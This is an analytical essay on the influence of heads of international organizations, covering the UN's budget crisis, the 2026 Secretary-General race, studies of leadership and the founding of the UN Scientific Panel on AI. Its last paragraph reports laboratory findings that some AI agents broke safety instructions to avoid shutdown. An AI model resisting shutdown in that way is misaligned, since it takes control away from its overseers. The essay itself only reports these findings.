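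The present shortage is worse. Cole (2026), in *UN Secretary General contender backs reform after Trump demands*, reports that at the end of September 2026 members owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping. The United States is the largest debtor. The UN's own rules deepened the shortage. When members did not pay, the UN spent less than its budget, then had to credit the difference to members as savings, even to those that had never paid. Guterres warned of a "race to bankruptcy", and in June the Assembly changed the refund rule.

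The regular budget for 2026 abolished about 2,900 posts. Guterres's reform programme, UN80, has also moved staff to cheaper cities and merged offices. Senior management posts account for only 3 percent of the agreed cuts, according to Cole, so most of the losses are among the people who write drafts and run programmes. *Make the U.N. Great Again* (Gowan and Forti 2026) reports that UN insiders said the next Secretary-General may have to manage a decline.

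Governments can apply this kind of pressure without a vote or an explanation. It is imprecise, though, because unpaid dues hurt programmes the debtor likes along with those it doesn't. Donors of voluntary money can make more precise threats. In a July debate among candidates for Secretary-General, recorded in the United Nations' *UN Town Hall*, Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, said that when she was head of UN Women, a donor threatened to withdraw all its money if she went ahead with something it opposed. She said she went ahead and the donor withdrew the money. She named neither the donor nor the issue, and she was campaigning, but her account fits the way earmarked funding works.

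### The contest to succeed Guterres

On 4 December 2026, with 27 days of Guterres's term left, the Security Council still had no successor to recommend. Its members vote in secret straw polls, marking each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In some rounds the five permanent members use red ballots, so a red "discourage" indicates a likely veto.

The tenth poll, on 30 November, was one of these. AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives its results, and Louis's *UNSC deadlocked over next secretary-general despite 40-day deadline* (2026) gives those of the poll ten days earlier.

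| Candidate | Encourage, 20 Nov. | Permanent members against, 20 Nov. | Encourage, 30 Nov. | Permanent members against, 30 Nov. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica, head of UNCTAD | 10 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates, diplomat | 7 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana, UN ambassador | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina, head of the IAEA | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

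Only Grynspan has the nine votes needed for a recommendation, and at least one permanent member opposes each of the four candidates. A permanent member can drop its opposition, as France did in 1996. But Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflict, told the Associated Press that a vacancy "becomes more credible with each passing day".

The Charter has no rule for a vacancy. The Council could name an acting head, or the General Assembly might extend Guterres's term. The Assembly has done this once, in 1950, after the Soviet Union vetoed the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, over his support for the war effort in Korea. The Assembly extended Lie's term by three years, but Moscow refused to work with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, told Reuters that without a Secretary-General the UN could continue basic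 operations but not make senior appointments or handle the budget.

Candidates for UN secretary-general need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, which affects who runs and what they are willing to say. AFP's *UN leadership hopefuls stress need for peace and restoring confidence* (2026) found that candidates at the first public hearings, in April, avoided positions that might antagonize the governments choosing among them. When a diplomat asked Grossi how he would keep senior appointments independent of governments, he talked about geographical balance and did not address independence directly, according to *Snap Reaction* by 1 for 8 Billion, a group that campaigns for a more open selection. In July a moderator asked Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, which issue he would champion without the support of the great powers. He spoke of building trust and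 named no issue.

Staying silent can also draw criticism. Human rights groups fault Grynspan for not defending Francesca Albanese, the UN's investigator on Palestinian rights, when Costa Rica refused to let Albanese in to collect an honorary degree. The United States had put sanctions on Albanese, so defending her would probably have hurt Grynspan's standing with a government whose consent she needs. Keeping quiet may not have been enough, because a group of Republican lawmakers has asked the administration to veto Grynspan anyway over her alleged views on abortion.

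Grynspan made the boldest claim about the office when she said, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidate Series* (2026), that a Secretary-General needs nobody's permission to offer mediation. She also called the UN "very risk averse". She was talking about peacemaking, where the Charter and long practice support her, not about new institutions. Nusseibeh entered the race in October and has made independence central to her campaign, according to Politis' *Λάνα Νουσεϊμπέ* (2026).

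In July, the candidates mostly offered to bring people together on AI. Grynspan praised the scientific work that Guterres had convened and wanted companies and civil society involved in decisions about AI. Rodrigues Birkett called for a governance framework that would protect jobs and creativity without stifling innovation. Grossi was the most sceptical, and his view matters because he runs the agency that many people propose as a model. He said that checking autonomous weapons the way the IAEA checks nuclear material "would be an illusion". IAEA inspectors compare amounts of physical material with what a state has declared, whereas AI is a different kind of object that companies develop in many jurisdictions. He preferred a platform where governments and developers agree on rules of behaviour.

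Bachelet had the longest record on AI. As the UN's human rights chief in 2021, she led a report that recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and placing moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). She is not among the leaders in the November polls, though nothing public links that to her views on AI.

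### Did governments punish these heads for having power?

The punishments suggest that heads matter, since governments would have little reason to remove a figurehead, but they don't prove it. Bustani's case is the strongest evidence. He directed inspectors with treaty rights, and if Iraq had joined the treaty, they could have entered without a vote of the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The administration therefore had a specific reason to fear him, though that may not have been its motive for seeking his removal.

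Boutros-Ghali and M'Bow are weaker evidence that governments punish heads who go too far. Boutros-Ghali could not have imposed a tax or raised a standing force, and neither idea had come close to a vote. M'Bow's information agenda came mainly from governments and did not bind any newspaper. Both men were convenient targets because they were conspicuous, Boutros-Ghali in an American election and M'Bow in a quarrel between blocs, and governments may punish heads for being visible as readily as for being powerful.

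A head can rarely get new rules or new money when a major state objects. Every proposal of Boutros-Ghali's that Washington seriously opposed failed. Objections do less to undo what already exists. UNESCO worked for 19 years without the United States, and WHO is working without it now, with less money. The OPCW kept its inspectors after Bustani was removed. A powerful government can get rid of a head within months, but it needs other governments' votes to close an organization.

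Punishing one head also did little to make later heads passive. In 1996 Washington chose Annan, someone it could work with, but he launched more initiatives than Boutros-Ghali had. In 2004 he called the American invasion of Iraq illegal, and he still finished his second term. Gowan similarly suggests that the present contest may have to be messy to produce a leader the big powers will listen to. Critics think Guterres lacks that standing because he has fallen out with both Washington and Moscow.

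Some of Boutros-Ghali's proposals, such as the mission reserve and the Peacebuilding Commission, outlasted his tenure. The commission is now on the United States' list of bodies to leave. A US withdrawal will not close it, because the General Assembly and the Security Council created it together and only they can end it.

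## Did the head make the difference, and did the result last?

Whether a head made the difference and whether the result lasted are separate questions, and the answers often differ. The Peacebuilding Commission grew out of a proposal in Boutros-Ghali's 1992 report and has outlasted him. That does not prove he caused it, because governments set it up thirteen years later, under another Secretary-General. The International Energy Agency has lasted for half a century, though governments would probably have built something similar without the OECD's officials. Annan's staff chose many details of the Millennium Development Goals, but the goals expired in 2015.

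### What would governments have done without the official?

Cox's claim about leadership had many supporters by 1999, but that year the American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued in *A New Statecraft* that none of them had tested it properly. He said scholars usually picked a successful negotiation, found an energetic official at the centre of it and credited the official. Tolba was one of his examples. Moravcsik asked instead whether governments could have done the same work themselves, and whether they did.

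An official with no vote, money or troops can influence a negotiation only through information and ideas, by proposing something new, suggesting compromises, or rallying support among companies, unions and voters. Moravcsik's (1999) rejoinder to a critic, *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, sets out two conditions for this to matter. Governments must lack information or ideas that they need for a good deal, and the official must have better access to them than governments do. The official's efforts are redundant if governments already have the ideas and futile if they do not want a deal.

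Moravcsik tested this on five major negotiations, spanning forty years, in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Community's executive arm, the Commission, had about 15,000 staff and could propose laws. But changing the Community's treaties required unanimity among governments, and the Commission had no vote, so any influence it had on the treaties had to be informal, like that of most executive heads.

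| Negotiation | Officials usually credited | What Moravcsik found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty of Rome, 1955–57 | Jean Monnet | German and Dutch politicians proposed the common market, which Monnet opposed until late in the talks |
| Farm policy, 1960s | Walter Hallstein and Sicco Mansholt | France and Germany agreed on high prices, the opposite of the Commission's plan |
| European Monetary System, 1978–79 | Roy Jenkins | The French president and German chancellor started the talks and controlled them |
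| Single European Act, 1985 | Jacques Delors and Arthur Cockfield | The Commission and the European Parliament made a real but secondary difference |
| Maastricht Treaty, 1991 | Jacques Delors | Governments supplied plenty of drafts, and Germany won nearly every dispute over the single currency |

Moravcsik concluded that officials' interventions were generally "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive". Jenkins estimated that he contributed less than a quarter of the outcome of the Franco-German monetary plan, and Moravcsik thought even that was too high.

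He also considered why officials might have an advantage over governments. If the reason were unusual skill, the same person should succeed repeatedly. But Hallstein's apparent run of successes ended in 1965, when he challenged President de Gaulle over farm finance. France boycotted the Community for six months, and Hallstein lost his post. Delors did well in 1985, but in 1991 governments voted almost unanimously against even discussing a draft treaty that he had helped to organize.

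Three other explanations are no stronger. Governments did not regard the Commission as an impartial mediator, and smaller member states often filled that role. The European Parliament could claim to represent the public, but governments ignored its draft of a new treaty. Expertise did not help the Commission much either, because its officials struggled to follow the farm schemes that national experts kept inventing.

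### The exception

The Single European Act was a package deal to remove barriers to trade within the Community, such as customs checks and differing product standards. The Commission's plan listed nearly 300 measures. Many were old ideas that officials had set aside, but no government had put them together.

Moravcsik attributes this to problems inside countries. The large firms that stood to gain had not yet organized. The ministries that regulated each industry often sided with the companies that the old rules protected. No single minister had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine customs forms, food rules and telephone services in one plan, but a small secretariat that dealt with all of these subjects could combine them.

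The institution deserved more credit than its leader. Karl-Heinz Narjes, Cockfield's predecessor, had been pursuing a similar programme since 1981. When Delors toured the capitals before taking office, he found broad support only for opening the internal market, and none for the monetary and defence plans he preferred. The officials drew governments' attention to an agreement those governments already had reason to want, but did not change who gained most from it. The governments took over once they were paying attention.

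### How far the European result travels

Moravcsik infers that governments missed nothing because he found almost no participants or later writers who said that the negotiators had overlooked a better deal. That test would not detect a deal that nobody thought of. All five negotiations also ended in agreement, so the sample cannot show whether an official might have rescued talks that collapsed, though he fairly replies that each included many proposals that failed.

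Moravcsik gives two ways to generalize from Europe. The Commission was larger and more prestigious than most secretariats, so if it rarely mattered, weaker ones should matter even less. But the Community's dozen or so members needed little help, because they were rich democracies with capable civil services and had dealt with each other for decades. UN negotiations involve nearly 200 governments, some with only a few diplomats for a subject, so a secretariat may matter more there.

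The history of UNEP supports the more cautious reading. Caribbean governments had no plan of their own, so they asked UNEP's staff for one. On climate, the US government had its own scientists and redesigned the process to suit itself. International officials are probably most useful to governments with small bureaucracies, but whether a regime works seldom depends on those governments' consent.

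The UNAIDS board is a harder case for Moravcsik because the agencies won permanent seats that the donors had not planned to give them. This changed who held power, not just how quickly the parties agreed. But the agencies could also withhold cooperation, so the case falls outside the purely informal influence he tested.

### Young's reply

Oran Young, an American political scientist who studies environmental regimes, described three kinds of leadership in a 1991 essay. A structural leader acts for a state and turns its wealth or power into bargaining strength. An entrepreneurial leader uses negotiating skill to frame the issues and put a deal together. An intellectual leader changes how the negotiators think about the problem. Young thought that building a regime depends in large part on how these kinds of leadership interact.

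Executive heads can rarely be structural leaders, because they have no armies or markets of their own. Kissinger was a structural leader in founding the International Energy Agency. Tolba and Dunkel fit the entrepreneurial type, while Hammarskjöld was an intellectual leader when he drew general rules from the Suez force.

In *Comment on Andrew Moravcsik, "A New Statecraft?"*, Young (1999) called the article "powerfully argued and provocative" but disagreed with it. According to Moravcsik's rejoinder, Young's main objection was that governments get stuck even when a good deal exists, because they make threats and public commitments to win better terms and then cannot back down. On this view, a skilful outsider can free them. Young pointed to negotiations that dragged on for years, such as the nuclear arms talks and the GATT trade rounds, and to the troubled talks on climate and the law of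 the sea.

Moravcsik replied that governments usually stall because of politics at home. Arms talks moved slowly until Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims, and then finished almost at once. Climate talks failed because governments did not want to pay the short-term costs. He also doubted that a mediator could discover what governments were hiding from each other, since they would have the same reason to hide it from the mediator. He wrote that casually crediting Tolba with success on ozone is as misleading as blaming failures on clumsy negotiators.

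Dunkel's trade draft and Tolba's figures for CFC cuts both filled gaps that governments had left open, as Young would expect. But the United States and Europe still had to settle their farm dispute themselves, and American negotiators might have reached similar figures without Tolba.

Young's categories describe what a leader does but, as Moravcsik pointed out, they don't predict when leadership will work. Both men agreed that the importance of such leadership varies with the issue and the institution. The disagreement is about how often governments lack a broker, and evidence from Europe alone cannot settle it.

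### Studies of individual heads

The best evidence about personality would compare many heads with similar powers, but few studies come close. In *Executive Heads and the Role of Intergovernmental Organizations*, Kille and Scully (2003) studied six UN Secretaries-General and four Commission presidents. They used the heads' answers to questions to score how "expansionist" each one's leadership style was, and separately used historical accounts to measure how each behaved in office. Heads with higher scores were generally more willing to try to raise their organization's standing.

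That supports the common-sense view that personality affects ambition. But the study covers only ten people in two very different organizations, and it measures attempts rather than results. Boutros-Ghali, for example, tried hard to strengthen the UN, but governments refused most of what he asked for.

In *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations*, Nina Hall and Ngaire Woods group the obstacles heads face into three types: legal and political limits, shortages of money and staff, and the organization's own bureaucracy. They use interviews and earlier studies to argue that heads can push back against each type. Mahler did so when he let WHO's AIDS programme raise its own money and report directly to him. Such examples show that a head can overcome an obstacle, but not how often heads fail to.

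Governments also influence the outcome before a head takes office. *Effective Leadership in International Organisations* (Hall and Woods, 2016), a study of 11 organizations, found that governments often choose politically convenient candidates and leave their role undefined. The political scientist Michael Schroeder has argued that governments may avoid candidates with bold ideas. This makes comparisons between heads hard to interpret. If governments mostly choose cautious people, the record understates what a bold head could do. It also gives a bold head too much credit if governments already wanted change when they made the appointment.

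The largest data set, from *Institutionalized authority and personal traits of executive heads in international organizations* (Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa, 2025), covers 18 organizations from 1980 to 2020. *Measuring the Influence of Executive Heads in International Organizations* (Takahashi, Suzuki and Yukawa, 2022) explains how an earlier version was built. That version records 128 heads up to 2015, with details such as their age, education and previous posts. It also gives each organization one point for each of eight powers its head may hold, such as proposing agenda items, drafting the budget or appointing staff.

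| Organization | Average score for the head's powers, 1980–2015 (out of 8) |
| --- | --- |
| United Nations | 8.0 |
| European Commission | 6.0 |
| Commonwealth | 5.0 |
| OECD | 4.0 |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | 1.8 |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | 0.0 |

These scores count powers without weighting them by importance. The UN scores higher than the Commission, although the Commission has the sole right to propose Community laws and the Secretary-General cannot bind anyone. The UN's score also stayed at the maximum throughout, so formal powers cannot explain why Annan launched so many more lasting initiatives than Boutros-Ghali did.

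A head's personal standing may sometimes make up for weak formal powers. Surin Pitsuwan, a former Thai foreign minister, became head of ASEAN in 2008, the year a cyclone devastated Myanmar. He had no formal authority over disaster relief, but Takahashi and colleagues report that he led the organization's humanitarian effort and dealt with other countries on its behalf. They also find that organizations of democracies give their heads more authority.

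The data cannot yet show whether particular heads create lasting regimes. The 2025 article instead uses them to study how organizations adopt liberal norms. The data cover only organizations that deal with many subjects, which leaves out WHO, UNEP, the IAEA and the IMF. They start in 1980, so they also leave out Hammarskjöld.

For now, the closest thing to a test of whether a head's personality matters is to compare two heads of the same organization, such as Nakajima and Brundtland at WHO. It is also possible to compare one head in two situations, such as Hammarskjöld at Suez and in the Congo.

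### How often international organizations survive

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the international organizations created since 1815 have ceased to exist. Scholars had long assumed that such organizations almost never die.

An organization can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie*, examined international economic organizations from 1950 onwards. About 52 percent were alive and working, about 10 percent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 percent were "zombies", which carry on without doing much of what governments founded them to do. So about two in five of the surviving organizations were zombies.

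The two death rates differ partly because the studies cover different organizations and periods. Gray's data start after the Second World War, while the organizations in the longer study also had to survive two world wars. Both studies cover formal organizations that governments belong to. Secretariat entrepreneurship often produces funds, panels or sets of goals instead, and nobody has calculated a comparable rate for those.

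Gray found that organizations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. Other researchers also link survival to larger, more autonomous secretariats. This fits Johnson's view that insulation protects an organization, but the causation could be reversed if governments give good staff and more freedom to the organizations they already value and let the others decline.

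In a newer policy brief for the UN University, Gray replaces the three categories with four: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. She compares an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record. This is more practical than asking whether an organization is "in crisis", and it would quickly show the effect of the recent cuts at UNAIDS. But it measures activity rather than effect, so the Global Compact could look healthy because its members keep filing reports.

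Losing a member is usually less dangerous than it looks. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that some kinds of withdrawal can hasten an organization's death, but the departure of a dominant regional power can prompt reform or leave the organization more resilient. UNESCO's 19 years without the United States fit that finding. The current American departures are a harder test because they affect dozens of bodies at once and coincide with a wider funding shortage.

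The head may matter more in keeping an institution alive than in starting one. *Institutional leadership during tough times* (Zaccaria 2023) compares how economic organizations responded to threats. When China and other countries founded a rival, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the World Bank's leaders adapted with reforms and new policies. The new bank's leaders used the COVID-19 pandemic to expand beyond infrastructure. The WTO's leaders could do little when the United States blocked the appointment of its appeals judges, because they had few powers to set the agenda or mediate, and they were not very active.

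The comparison is suggestive, but the two organizations faced unequal threats. The World Bank faced a competitor, while the WTO's most powerful member was using the consensus requirement to disable it from inside. A bolder WTO head might have protested more publicly and still not gotten any judges appointed.

### Sixteen attempts compared

The table shows how sixteen attempts score on the five questions for judging a regime, and whether a state had already proposed the central idea. "Partly" under money usually means the funding is a share of a budget that governments control, or pledges that donors must renew.

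| Attempt | Had a state proposed it? | Legal basis | Own money | Outlasted the head | Powerful states take part | Would be missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN peacekeeping (Hammarskjöld, 1956) | Yes, Canada | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| International Energy Agency (van Lennep, 1974) | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Caribbean environment plan (Tolba, 1981) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
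| Ozone protocol (Tolba, 1987) | Yes, the Nordic states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate panel (Tolba, 1988) | Yes, the United States | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| UNAIDS (six agencies, 1996) | Yes, donors | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Trade agreements (Dunkel, 1991) | Yes, GATT members | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Standing troop agreements (Boutros-Ghali, 1992) | Yes, in the 1945 Charter | Yes | No | No | No | No |
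| Nuclear inspection protocol (Blix, 1997) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Global Compact (Annan, 1999) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Millennium Development Goals (Annan, 2001) | Yes, rich donors | Partly | No | Yes, until 2015 | Partly | Partly |
| Global Fund (Annan, 2001) | Yes, France | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sovereign bankruptcy (IMF, 2001) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
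| Tobacco convention (Brundtland, 2003) | No, two lawyers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Responsibility to protect (Annan, 2005) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Pandemic agreement (Tedros, 2025) | Yes, Chile | Not yet | No | Too early | No | Not yet |

These scores are judgments, and some were close calls. The climate panel would have scored higher on powerful states before the United States left it. Someone who puts more weight on the Council debates over Libya might say that governments would miss the responsibility to protect if it were gone.

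Of the 16 attempts, 14 have at least a partial legal basis and 13 outlasted the head who promoted them, but only six get a clear "yes" on whether anyone would miss them. States had already proposed four of those six, the inspection protocol came from the IAEA's staff, and the origin of the International Energy Agency is unclear.

The table has too few cases to rule out chance as the explanation for this apparent support for Moravcsik. With the energy agency left out, governments would clearly miss four of the nine results that a state had proposed first, and one of the six that came from elsewhere. If those five had been spread at random among the fifteen, four or more would still have fallen among the nine about 29 percent of the time.

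The timing of a state's proposal is also a crude measure of who mattered, because France's idea for an AIDS fund still needed Annan to bring the parties together.

### What the successes have in common

Sudden shocks often preceded new regimes, but they also preceded the unfinished pandemic agreement and the failed bankruptcy plan. A shock gets governments' attention and leaves them less time to write their own plan, but it does not make them willing to accept the burdens of a new regime.

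Success has gone most consistently with the support of a major power. The United States wanted or eventually accepted all six of the results that governments would clearly miss, and it did not support the two clearest failures, standing UN troops and the bankruptcy plan. American support does not guarantee success, since Washington also wanted a single AIDS programme, and UNAIDS has been shrinking. That support can also end, as it did for the climate panel and the WTO's appeals judges.

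This condition makes it harder to credit heads with creating regimes. A powerful government that already wants a regime will most likely get one without the head's help, and that help is rarely enough when no powerful government wants one. A head is most likely to make a difference when important governments would accept a result but have not agreed on its form or on who should lead. Annan's call for the Global Fund and Dunkel's draft both came at such a moment.

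A secretariat's exclusive expertise explains less than one might expect. It helped the AIDS agencies and the nuclear inspectors, but the IMF's staff lost even though they probably knew more about debt crises than anyone. On ozone, chemical companies had the crucial knowledge about substitutes. Johnson and Urpelainen's comparison of technical and ordinary bodies suggests the same.

An existing legal power saves time once governments are willing to act, as it did for the nuclear inspectors, but it does little before then. WHO did not use its treaty power for decades, and governments have never used the UN Charter's provision for troop agreements.

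Dedicated money matters most when a regime requires poorer countries to do something expensive, as the ozone protocol does. Such money did less for the Global Compact, which has no grants to withhold. Money may also reflect support rather than cause success, since governments pay for what they already want.

### The missing failures

None of these conditions was present in every success and absent from every failure, and sixteen cases would be too few to separate their effects anyway. Annan accounts for four of the cases and Tolba for three, so one unusual career can look like a general rule. American policy was also a factor in nearly all the cases.

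Case selection is a bigger problem, as it was with Johnson's cases. Proposals that a head never circulated, or dropped after a polite conversation with an ambassador, leave few records. The table includes only a few clear failures, and each is there because it was famous.

Including the missing cases would almost certainly lower the success rate. It could also make the backing of a major power look less important than it does here, if many forgotten proposals had that backing and still failed. To find these cases, researchers would have to search secretariat archives for every plan a head proposed during a fixed period, then trace the outcome of each.

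## What UN leaders have created on AI so far

Proposals that heads abandon usually leave few records, but António Guterres has campaigned publicly on AI, and governments have answered most of his proposals within the past three years. He first called for rules in the General Assembly in 2017, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). His campaign has led to two new UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (Scientific Panel) has 40 experts who assess research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states, companies and other groups.

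### From a digital panel to an Assembly resolution

In July 2018 Guterres appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma, to look at digital technology in general. In June 2020 he responded to its report with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, in which he proposed an advisory body on AI. He did not appoint one until more than three years later, although he didn't need a vote to do it. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and governments were worried enough about AI to want advice.

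In December 2018 Canada and France had already announced a more specific plan, an international panel on AI modelled on the climate panel. The United States resisted, and in 2020 the plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group of mostly rich democracies. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, a group of governments agreed to support a scientific report on AI safety led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The idea of a scientific panel did not originate with Guterres, but he pressed for one inside the UN, where every government has a vote.

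The UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body began work in October 2023 with 39 members, who served as individuals. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared on 19 September 2024 with seven recommendations. One of the body's main criticisms was that existing efforts left most countries out. Seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. The members considered proposing an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being, adding that more serious risks might later justify monitoring, verification and enforcement.

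Three days after the report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement annexed to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In it they promised to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The final report can hardly have persuaded them, because diplomats had been negotiating drafts of the Compact since the spring. The advisory body's interim report of December 2023 probably mattered more, since it had suggested regular expert assessments like those on climate.

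Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, which began in January 2025. A draft of 24 June added a clause limiting both bodies to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United States let it pass, though on the same day it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against that text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

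### What governments accepted and what they dropped

The table compares the advisory body's recommendations with what governments agreed to in the Compact or in the UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

| Recommendation | What governments agreed to | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | Panel with an annual report and optional briefs, for civilian AI only and without policy advice | Accepted with limits |
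| Policy dialogue twice a year, where governments would also share serious AI incidents | Dialogue once a year for up to two days, with no mention of incidents | Weakened |
| Exchange for AI standards, with a register of definitions | An appeal to standards bodies to work together | Dropped as a UN body |
| Network of centres offering training, computing power and data | General promises, and a place on the Dialogue's agenda | Weakened |
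| Global fund for AI | A request that Guterres report on voluntary financing | Postponed |
| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance | Weakened |
| AI office reporting to the Secretary-General | An office for digital technology in general, built from his technology envoy's office | Accepted in a broader form |

Governments most readily accepted proposals that placed little burden on them and did not oblige them to do anything. The most important omission for safety is the advisory body's proposal that governments voluntarily tell each other about AI failures their own agencies could not handle. A government can still raise an incident at the Dialogue, but nobody is responsible for collecting incident reports.

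Guterres has kept trying to get the fund created. At the formal launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, he said he would soon start consulting governments and possible donors, but the fund was still a proposal in November 2026. Annan's health fund was set up much faster, but rich governments were already planning it when he called for it.

Governments also disagreed over control of the Scientific Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments broadly agreed to keep the big technology companies at a distance.

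Governments also wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics. UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, so governments did not want to hand the panel's secretariat to Guterres's digital office. They preferred a working group of all the agencies that deal with AI. But they could not agree on detailed rules and settled for what Oweke calls a vague resolution.

The resolution asks the Secretary-General to arrange support using capacities from across the UN system, and this vague wording left UN officials room to decide how to do this. His Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, and the telecommunication union (ITU) and UNESCO supply some of the staff. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is a former Indian diplomat who helped run the staff of the 2018 panel. The arrangement complies with the resolution, but the digital office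 now has the central role that governments had declined to give it.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The resolution gave Guterres the job of choosing the panel's members. His open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. His digital office, ITU and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, and he then sent the Assembly a single list of 40 names. The resolution required a balance of regions and sexes, allowed at most two members of any nationality or employer, and excluded UN staff. The list had 19 women and 21 men, and included two Americans and two Chinese.

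In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on the list, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Russia, China and most American allies voted in favour. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

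The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. AP reports that she complained about the "non-transparent way" its members were chosen and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The US government also rejected the Dialogue and any UN attempt to regulate AI.

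Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation. Its delegate said that Neznamov's close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank, raised the risk of a conflict of interest. Tunisia also abstained. The Assembly could not reject one expert without voting down the whole list, so the right to compose the list gave Guterres more influence than a right to nominate individuals would have.

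The vote shows that an executive head can get the Assembly to approve a panel despite US opposition, because the United States has no veto there. The United States lost heavily, but the defeat had little effect on it because the panel can't make anyone do anything.

### Terms, money and staff

The members serve until 11 February 2029. The resolution calls for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and on 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel must present a report each year at the Global Dialogue and may brief the Assembly up to twice a year. It can also publish shorter papers at any time.

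The resolution tells the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites donations. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, confirm that the UN set aside no new money from its regular budget. The panel's first publication, United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), thanks four donors for making the panel's work possible: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder.

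The same publication lists 21 staff. Nine, including Gill, work for the digital office, and nine are note-takers on loan from UN agencies and departments. The other three help with editing and drafting. They belong to the UN University and answer to the panel on content, an arrangement meant to protect the panel's independence.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that these protections are too weak. They object that the panel names its donors but not the amounts or conditions. The panel also has not published the declarations of interest that the resolution requires its members to make. The critics want a standing committee on conflicts of interest and a barrier between the panel's scientific work and the digital office, which has its own policy aims. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended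 the panel, so at least one of the critics wanted it to exist.

Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not prove that anyone altered a finding, and Tucker and colleagues say the same of the donors. But the panel's only power is its credibility, so even the appearance of a conflict of interest weakens the panel.

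Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the AI panel's reports, as they can with the climate panel's summaries. The United Nations says the AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval, and the resolution requires the panel only to present its report. On paper, this makes it freer than the climate panel. It also leaves governments less committed to its conclusions, because they never have to accept them line by line.

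### The first report

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, while a full climate assessment takes six or seven years. The report summarizes existing research and covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

Some of its findings are about who controls the technology. The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems.

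The panel also reported that, in one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes of ethics and company commitments, but found that governments and companies rarely measure whether these work.

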